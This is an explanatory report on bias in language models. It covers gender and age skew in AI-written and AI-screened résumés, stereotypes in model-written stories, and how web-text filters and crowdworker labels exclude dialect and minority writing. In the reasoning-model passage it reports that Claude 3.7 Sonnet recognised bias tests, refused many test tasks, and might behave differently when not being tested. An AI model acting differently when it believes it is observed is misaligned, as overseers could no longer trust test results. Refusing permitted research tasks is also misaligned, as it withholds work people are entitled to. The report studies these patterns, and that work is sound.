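The researchers randomly assigned some participants to search for occupations, but those participants chose which pictures to upload. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women will probably pick a young woman and guess a low age, whatever Google shows. The researchers therefore compared these participants with people in the control group who already believed that an occupation was mostly female or mostly male. The age gap was 0.84 years wider among those who had searched for pictures, which is the best estimate of what the pictures added.

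The control group also gave an ideal age for a new employee. They preferred younger people for the occupations they associated with women. This correlation (0.58) was much stronger than those for status and pay.

### Résumés from GPT-4o mini

In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for the same 54 occupations. Most of the prompts included one of 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The model wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in all. The prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and years of experience, so the model had to invent them.

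Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 years less experience. The gap does not depend on the chosen names. When the researchers left out the name and told the model to pick a gender, the men it described were still 1.3 years older than the women.

The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher than young ones, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, though, women scored higher than men.

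The differences in score are small. After accounting for name and occupation, ten more years of age added about 0.4 points out of 100, and this effect was about 0.4 points larger for men. Such gaps matter only if an employer ranks hundreds of similar applicants and reads the top few. Age and score were weakly correlated (0.27), and part of that correlation is reasonable because older applicants usually have more experience.

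The model scored résumés it had written, so the names and contents changed together. An older man's résumé may have scored well because of his name or because the model had given him a longer career. GPT-4o mini is also several generations old, so the numbers can't be applied to current systems.

### Hiring tests that favour women in some jobs

A November 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examines résumé writing separately from résumé scoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random.

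After the researchers removed direct references to gender from the résumés, a classifier still identified the applicant's assigned gender 81% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if the genders were equally common. The wording of AI-written résumés may therefore reveal applicants' gender even when an employer hides their names before screening.

Across all occupations, the average gap in screening scores between women and men was close to zero. But women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. The results also depended on the model and on whether the résumé stated the applicant's gender or only implied it through a name.

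An average near zero can come from a model that ignores gender, or from one that favours women as nurses and men as engineers, steering both towards the jobs they already dominate. News reports on the study emphasised different figures. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, stresses that models can hurt women twice, by writing them weaker résumés and then scoring them lower. Its headline adds that women in IT got lower pay recommendations, which is true of some occupations but not of the average.

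The résumés were artificial and played no part in real hiring decisions. Employers also differ in how they use such scores, so the size of the effect on hiring is unknown.

### Stories from 23 models

Developers often test for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions, and recent models get nearly perfect scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used test of this kind. But a model that recognises a stereotype in a question may still use it in its own writing, so *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write stories instead.

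1. They gave each model a prompt that fixed one fact about the main character, such as "woman" or "high income", and a situation, such as going to a job interview. With 79 facts and 36 situations, this made 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the parts into each of ten languages.
2. They collected about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words from 23 models.
3. Three language models read each story and recorded the character's age, job, religion and other attributes, 19 in total.
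4. The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often. They divided how common an attribute was among characters with the fixed fact by how common it was among all characters, a ratio called lift. If 6% of all characters have administrative jobs, but 15% of the women do, the lift is 2.5. They kept pairs with a lift of at least 2 that were also statistically significant.
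5. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. A pair counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more.

Each of the 23 models produced about 200 harmless associations and between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful ones. All of them gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Larger and more capable models did no better. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suspected that this was due to shared training data and similar methods of later training, but they tested neither explanation.

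The associations also varied by language. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so a developer who tests only in English will miss many of them. The link between women and administrative support jobs was one of the few that appeared in all ten.

The minimum lift of 2 makes weaker gender stereotypes hard to detect. If half of the characters are women, an occupation in which every character is a woman has a lift of 2. An occupation with 80% women has a lift of 1.6 and falls below the minimum, although most readers would notice the pattern. The low number of gender associations in the results is therefore not good evidence that models no longer produce gender stereotypes.

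The raters judged harm, not accuracy, so an association they rated harmful can still match real statistics. About 90% of the raters were white, and all lived in one country, so they may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

### The missing female animals

Parents and teachers can now use Google's Gemini Storybook to produce illustrated stories for children (UW News, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, August 2026). In *Neutrality Bites*, the study announced in that article, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a sentence in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. The prompt gave no hint of the animal's gender. Using seven animals and four places, they collected 23,800 short stories and counted the pronouns. They compared the results with answers from 1,327 people who had completed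 nearly the same sentence about a river.

| | Feminine | Masculine | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| Six models, all places | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
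| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

Only 513 of the models' 23,800 stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reports that male animals appear about twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books, but appeared 19 times as often in the models' stories.

Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid gender when a prompt leaves it open, and that this has made female characters rarer. The river stories, which allow the fairest comparison with people, partly support this. The models left out gender more often than people did, which reduced the share of feminine characters by about four fifths and the share of masculine characters by about one fifth.

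The results for individual models fit the explanation less well. OLMo3 avoided gender most, yet when it did choose one, it chose "he" 78% of the time, close to the 75% for people. GPT-5.1 avoided gender less often than people did, yet chose "he" 97% of the time, so too much neutrality can't explain its skew. It seems to default strongly to male characters, which a neutral pronoun sometimes hides. GPT-5.1 was also more skewed than the older GPT-4o, so newer models from the same company are not always fairer.

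The people in the comparison were readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, so they may not write as most people do. The stories were at most three sentences long, and a model might introduce more female characters in a whole book.

### What later training corrects, hides or overcorrects

The pronouns in those stories probably reflect both the text that the models learned from and the post-training that followed. Some of the correction is real, since current models rarely produce openly sexist answers, but several experiments suggest that stereotypes remain. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes a study by Yachao Zhao and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 completed sentences with stereotypes such as "women are nurses as men are surgeons" and then marked those same sentences as wrong.

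In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested models for implicit bias with a word-matching task. In the version for gender and careers, the model gets a mixed list of words about work and family and must put a man's or a woman's name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", next to each. The score is the share of work words given the man's name, plus the share of family words given the woman's name, minus 1. If Ben gets 80% of the work words and Julia gets 70% of the family words, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means a complete one. They ran 15 such tests, on race, gender, religion and health, and compared models that answered immediately with models that first reasoned step by step.

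| Models | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most informative because the same model was tested with and without reasoning, whereas the two OpenAI models may differ in other ways. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", a neutral word that people mostly use with bad things like damage or illness. Reasoning did not weaken these associations. It seems to help only where a model has learned that an association is objectionable, and even then it keeps the stereotype out of the answer without removing it from the model. A user who turns reasoning off to save time or money may get the stereotype back.

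Models' reasoning can also show traces of stereotypes. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026, Lee and Lai told models to sort names such as "Steve" by either a stereotypical rule ("always categorize men as related to career") or its reverse. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two open models showed the same pattern in most of the ten tests.

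The models also needed more tokens to link flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. They may therefore use more tokens for any unusual instruction, which would make the result weaker evidence of prejudice. Using more tokens costs money and takes time, but Lee and Lai did not show that it led to worse decisions about women.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the gender tests, using more tokens when the rule was stereotypical. Its reasoning often noted that the task was about bias, and sometimes identified the psychological test behind it. It also refused 21% of all tasks, nearly always in the race tests and mostly when the rule was stereotypical, whereas 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. Developers' safety training can therefore push models in opposite directions, and a model that recognises a bias test may behave differently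 when it screens real applicants.

Some results look like overcorrection. Popular AI (2026), in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, reports on a preprint in which researchers gave ten models 1,298 descriptions of conflicts and changed only details related to gender. For the same misconduct, the models blamed men more than women and showed them less sympathy. The experiment could not fully determine whether this came from harshness towards men or protectiveness towards the women they had wronged. Finkley and colleagues cite earlier work by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories also over-represented women in some male-dominated jobs. But more women in the output does not always mean fewer stereotypes. Mickel and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that models still described women and men differently after the number of women had risen.

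The models' judgements of harm are similarly uneven. In *StereoTales*, the models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than the British raters did, and stereotypes about age, income, education and religion as less harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research, which may explain the difference. A developer who relies on a model to check its own stories would miss more of the stereotypes about poor or old people.

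None of this proves that post-training caused the overcorrection. To show that, researchers would have to give the same test to a model before and after post-training, but the studies of stories and reasoning tested only finished models. Le Jeune and colleagues compared different instructions to the same finished models. The number of harmful associations tended to fall when they told the models not to use stereotypes, but stayed about the same as with no instruction when they asked for diverse and inclusive characters.

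## Web text and whose writing is filtered out

Before post-training, a language model learns from trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Developers discard most of the web text they collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). The filters are designed to remove foreign languages, obscene words and bad writing. None has a rule about race, class or sexuality, but some remove certain groups' writing far more often than others'.

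### From a crawl to training text

Text usually passes through five steps, and each can remove a group's writing without naming the group.

1. Crawling. A crawler starts from a list of known websites and may never reach one that few others link to.
2. Language detection. Software estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language. Pages that mix two languages get lower scores and may fail.
3. Rules and word lists. Simple rules drop text that does not look like ordinary prose, such as lines without a full stop, and pages that contain a banned word. The rule about full stops also catches song lyrics and chat.
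4. Removal of duplicates. Software deletes repeated text so that the model does not learn the same page many times over. If most of the text online in a small language consists of copies of a few works, this could leave very little. Audits have mostly looked at the other steps.
5. Quality scoring. A classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles a chosen sample of good writing. People who write differently from the sample score lower.

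### English and smaller languages

Most open text datasets draw on Common Crawl, whose October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. In July 2026, English was the main language of 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares such shares with each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column divides a language's share of pages by its share of speakers.

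| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Relative to their number of speakers, German and Japanese are even more over-represented than English, while many smaller languages barely appear. *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report from Keenable, quotes Common Crawl's figures for a slightly later crawl. Gujarati, which has about 65 million native speakers, made up 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, which has about 35 million, made up 0.0046%. In a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, those shares would be about 270,000 pages in Gujarati and 100,000 in Amharic,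 compared with nearly 900 million in English.

Estimates of English's share of the web depend on how it is measured. The survey company W3Techs found English on 49.6% of websites in July 2026. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, and argues that other methods favour English because they neglect multilingual websites.

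Language detectors also perform poorly on languages with little text online. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that a detector found no documents in Maay Maay, a language of southern Somalia, among 1,077,804 documents in a Somali collection. Maay Maay speakers may write little of the language online, earlier filters may have removed it, or the detector may have missed it.

*CommonLID* (2026), from Common Crawl, is a test of language detectors on web text in 109 languages. Common Crawl also asks speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites for its crawler's starting list, and researchers in Qatar contributed 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world. These suggestions should bring in more pages, but developers' filters can still remove those pages.

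### The blocklist behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a dataset of English text that Google researchers made from a single web crawl in April 2019 and used to train a model called T5. The researchers dropped every page that contained any word on a public blocklist. The blocklist's compilers wanted to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where an overcautious list does little harm because users can still type the word. When applied to whole pages, the same list can remove a medical article because it contains the word "sex".

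Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That was 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because longer pages are more likely to contain a banned word. They grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

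Web pages rarely come with information about their authors, so the researchers estimated dialect instead. They used a model that others had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. For each page, the model gave a probability for each of four varieties of English, and the researchers assigned the page to the most likely one.

| Estimated variety | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages left in C4 |
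|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

African American English is rare in C4 mostly because of the crawl or the other filters, and the blocklist explains only a small part of the shortage. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialect makes up just 0.11% of the version of C4 without the blocklist.

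Deas and colleagues also found that the dialect model makes many mistakes. They asked three native speakers to check 1,054 texts from C4 that the model had assigned to African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate therefore includes many pages that were probably not in the dialect. The blocklist still seems to remove text in the dialect disproportionately. A separate program detected each of 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", less often after the blocklist was applied than before.

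Dodge and colleagues also tested 22 kinds of identity terms, and mentions of sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. They did not publish a removal rate for these pages. When they read a small sample of the removed pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

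### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

Unlike a blocklist, which reacts to a single word, a quality classifier scores the whole text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description, training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. The classifier learned which words and short phrases are typical of each group, and its score for a new page is the probability that the page belongs to the first group. OpenAI used such scores to set each page's chance of staying in the data.

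The sample of good writing came from a narrow group of authors and websites. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men. In an open copy of the Reddit collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the pages, and the most common sources were large British and American news outlets.

To find out whose writing scores well, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which gave them similar texts by people in different places. They matched each school with official data on its size and area. Articles from larger schools scored higher, as did those from schools in cities and in areas with expensive homes and many graduates. After accounting for the other factors, articles from public schools scored 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than those from private schools.

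Each effect is modest, but together they add up. Doubling local home values or quadrupling the number of students adds about one point. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another is in a fully rural county where 15% do. If the urban school also has eight times as many students and local home values are four times as high, the researchers' model predicts a gap of about 13 points.

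Together, these characteristics explain only about 14% of the variation between schools. For individual articles, the topic matters much more. Among opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, while those using "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The main comparison between schools did not adjust for topic, so part of the gap may be because students in cities write more about national politics.

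The classifier's scores matched other standards of quality poorly, which weakens the argument that wealthier schools scored higher because they produce better writing. The researchers did not have the school articles graded, but they found that reliable and unreliable news sources scored equally well. On English exams, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The filter evidently measures how closely a text resembles its samples in topic and style, which is a poor substitute for accuracy or skill.

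### Ten filters and ten million websites

School newspapers represent only one kind of writer. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected pages on which website owners describe themselves from 10.3 million websites, along with one other page from each site. They used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and location from the self-description, then tested ten quality filters and language detectors on the other page.

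For most of the filters, the study looked at which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10%, and which would be lost if the developer dropped the bottom 10%. A filter that treated all occupations alike would keep 10% of each in the first case and remove 10% of each in the second. With the GPT-3-style classifier, 38% of the pages by news correspondents were in the top tenth, and 33% of the pages by home inspectors were in the bottom tenth. The remaining training text therefore includes plenty of journalism but less about home inspection topics such as damp and faulty wiring.

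A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit favoured writing by game developers and data scientists, while one trained on Wikipedia favoured writing by composers and sopranos. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak.

Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages under every filter, partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected organisations' professionally edited pages to do better. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its websites' scores.

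Language detectors often gave low scores to English pages from Asia. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained paragraphs in Chinese or another language, but the detectors also mislabelled English text that contained foreign names. Pages from Asia still had the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and page length. The researchers inferred locations from the self-descriptions and estimated that about 91% of their country labels were right.

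### What replaced these filters

Many developers now use language models to judge quality. A well-known example is FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024. Its makers had Llama 3 rate sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, because running the large model on every page would have cost far too much. The classifier selected 1.3 trillion tokens, according to *SmolLM2* (2025). Filtering can be very strict. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) describes keeping only the top 10% of pages in each language.

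African American English is even rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in C4. Using the same error-prone dialect model, Deas and colleagues identified it in 15,907 of FineWeb-Edu's 1.8 billion documents, or 0.0009%. The share was about 0.03% in FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, so the educational filter reduced the share roughly thirtyfold. Some of this reduction is intended, since lyrics and chat are rarely educational. But *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score. The filter may therefore exclude a clear explanation because it is written in another style.

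Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters on web pages in African American English and white mainstream English. Thirteen scored the African American English pages lower, including toxicity filters, whose training data often labels the dialect as more offensive. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their samples of good writing, so using Wikipedia this way does not always disadvantage the dialect.

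This experiment used pages to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 80%, but the native speakers had found real features of the dialect in fewer than a third of such texts in C4. Some of the 13 filters may have been reacting to lists of rappers' names. A second experiment avoided this problem by using texts from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday speech higher than tweets and hip-hop lyrics. But such transcripts are rare on the web, so less strict filters alone would not bring many of them into a dataset.

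Word lists are still a concern. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters, including C4's blocklist, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The blocklist flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. The figures were 77% for transgender people and 49% for cisgender people. For Central Americans it was 99%, although a rate that high in a small group could come from a few websites with similar text.

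These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they can't show how often the blocklist would remove an ordinary sentence about women. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) also found that filters for harmful content removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. Quality filters seemed to affect men more, but they did not necessarily remove harmful text.

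### What filtering gains and loses

Developers have good reasons to filter the raw web, which is full of spam, repeated legal notices, pornography and hate speech. Training a model on all of it would waste computing power, and the model could learn to reproduce the abuse. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable.

Filtering can also improve test results. *SmolLM2* compared models trained on equal amounts of text from FineWeb-Edu and from DCLM, another filtered dataset with more conversational text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on tests of academic knowledge, while those trained on DCLM scored higher on two tests of common sense. Training on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM gave scores close to the better of the two on most of the tests. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) reports that removing low-quality lines can shorten training, though the model that rated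 the lines sometimes marked "shut up" as toxic.

The gains vary by language and filter. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) found that two quality classifiers improved accuracy in Arabic, and that the educational one did better even though it kept less text. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that in German, a filter based on DCLM's data did better than unfiltered text, but one based on FineWeb-Edu's data did not. Excessive filtering can also make a model worse. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter lowered performance.

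Filters remove some abuse but leave a lot behind. The native speakers judged fewer of the texts with features of African American English to be stereotyped or inappropriate when the blocklist had been applied, but they still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes. These shares are rough because the three readers rarely agreed on what counted as a stereotype. Writers can get past a word list by misspelling a swear word or replacing a letter with an asterisk.

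Filters also remove text that people would keep. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share is probably lower for flagged text in general. Two students are also too few to represent the people the filters affect.

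The tests developers use to choose filters can miss the harm a filter does. Many consist of exam questions or descriptions of videos, which Deas and colleagues point out are unlikely to contain African American English. A developer could remove all writing in the dialect and see no change in the scores, even if the model became worse at understanding its speakers. Dodge and colleagues expect this kind of harm, but neither they nor the later auditors measured it by training the same model with and without the removed text. Such an experiment would show how much a filter harms each group and whether the improvement elsewhere justifies that harm.

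Loosening the filters would not necessarily give models a fair picture of the dialect. Of the C4 texts with recognisable features, the native speakers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were by companies imitating the dialect on social media. Deas and colleagues therefore recommend that speakers of the dialect help choose the sources. They also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English, which suggests that it matters more for models to understand the dialect than to write it. Lucy and colleagues note that some people would rather not have their writing in training data at all, so its removal is no loss to them.

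## Crowdworkers and the judgements in their labels

Developers can choose their examples carefully and still end up with biased data, because labelling those examples takes judgement. ImageNet's workers decided whether a picture matched a word. Other crowdworkers decide whether a post is offensive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Training treats their labels as correct, so the model learns to reproduce their opinions.

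### How platforms recruit and instruct raters

On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a researcher or company posts a batch of small tasks with instructions and a price per task, and workers pick the ones they want. The employer can restrict a batch to workers who live in certain countries or who pass a screening survey. Without such restrictions, the raters are whoever is available. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), people who do not speak African American English are over-represented on Mechanical Turk. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out that raters in Venezuela labelled one dataset of tweets, and that the dataset's makers did not consider whether these raters understood English well enough.

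Some employers give raters a detailed definition of hate speech, while others ask for a personal reaction. Payment per task rewards speed, so employers need to catch people who click at random. Some add attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, and others watch for unusual answers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) warned workers that they might get fewer tasks if their responses tended to be "very different from what we're looking for". Such a warning deters careless workers, but may also deter careful ones who disagree.

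### Five raters, one label

Employers usually collect several ratings of each item and keep the most common one. Suppose five raters judge the post "I saw his ass yesterday". In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him". Two raters know this and mark the post as harmless, while the other three mark it as offensive. The dataset records only "offensive" and omits the judgement of the two raters who understood the post best.

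Majority voting can almost erase a minority's view from a dataset. Suppose 20% of a platform's workers know a dialect and would mark posts written in it as harmless, while the other 80% would mark them as offensive. If each post gets five randomly chosen raters, "harmless" wins only when at least three of them know the dialect, which happens for about 6% of the posts. With 15 raters per post, it happens for only 0.4%. Majority voting works well for removing random mistakes, but it also discards the judgements of a better-informed minority.

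### Hate-speech labels and African American English

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets. The first contains about 25,000 tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second contains about 100,000 tweets, and five crowdworkers labelled each one as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

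The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with the same model that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more often crowdworkers had labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). Some of this correlation may come from how the tweets were chosen, because a search for listed terms finds only tweets that contain those terms, and these may not be typical of their dialect.

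Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. They counted how often each classifier flagged tweets that the crowdworkers had not considered offensive or abusive. They also ran both classifiers on two other sets of tweets, one labelled with estimated dialects and one written by people who had reported their race in a survey.

| | First classifier ("offensive") | Second classifier ("abusive") |
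|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability on other tweets, African American English | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Average probability on other tweets, white-aligned English | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Average probability, Black users | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Average probability, white users | 13.5% | 7.4% |

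The first classifier flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, about five times the rate for white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). Crowdworkers had presumably marked most of those tweets as offensive, so a classifier that nearly always labels tweets offensive would usually match their labels. The second classifier labelled as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

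Deas and colleagues found that the dialect model makes many mistakes, but the survey results do not depend on it and show a smaller gap in the same direction. Sap and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

Hiring experts to label the data does not solve the problem. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all five classifiers. The one trained on experts' labels still flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in language associated with white users. The problem also extends beyond dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

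### Telling raters about the writer

Sap and colleagues tested whether raters were misreading the dialect by having new groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the writer's likely race.

When workers saw neither a tweet's dialect nor its author's race, they judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This share fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the race. The share of ratings in which workers were personally offended fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when they saw the race, but the drop to 23.2% when they saw the dialect was not statistically significant.

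Raters can therefore label the same words differently depending on what they know about the writer. However, the extra instructions named a dialect or race and also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them. Some workers may have changed their answers to follow the instructions or to avoid seeming prejudiced, without interpreting the tweets any differently.

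### How much do raters' traits matter?

If disagreements come mainly from raters' backgrounds and beliefs, choosing different raters would change the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this with 641 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each person rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their attitudes.

Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs considered these posts less racist (correlation −0.57), so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in raters' average scores for them. Raters who believed that hate speech does serious harm considered the posts more racist (correlation 0.53). Both correlations are strong for short questionnaires.

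Part of the first relationship comes from overlap between the scale and the posts, though. The scale includes questions about whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist.

Raters' traits had much less to do with how they rated the five harmless posts in African American English. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism, explaining less than 1% of the variation. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, which the researchers had not expected. Only 13% of the raters were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

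In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters of varied race and politics for each post. This time, conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Swearing may explain some of this difference, because many of these posts could contain it, and conservative raters in the first study had also objected more to swearing in posts that were not in the dialect.

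Raters' beliefs affect their labels most when a post attacks a group. For harmless posts written in a dialect, there is only weak evidence that raters' traits explain their disagreements. Recruiting more Black raters might therefore change the labels less than recruiting people who know the dialect, or explaining the dialect to all raters.

### How choices between answers train a chatbot

Chatbot developers also collect judgements from raters, who typically see a question with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. If the scores of answers A and B are *a* and *b*, a common method sets the probability that a rater prefers A at e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these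 probabilities fit the raters' choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Training a chatbot with a reward model can erase a minority's preference even if no one combines the raters' labels by majority vote. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a formal answer and 20% prefer a chatty one. The reward model learns to score the formal answer about 1.4 points higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise its score would always answer formally. Developers usually also penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect.

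### Reward models and dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. It took 1,843 questions from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and rewrote the questions and answers with software that applies the dialect's grammar and pronunciation. A reward model was right if it scored the better answer higher.

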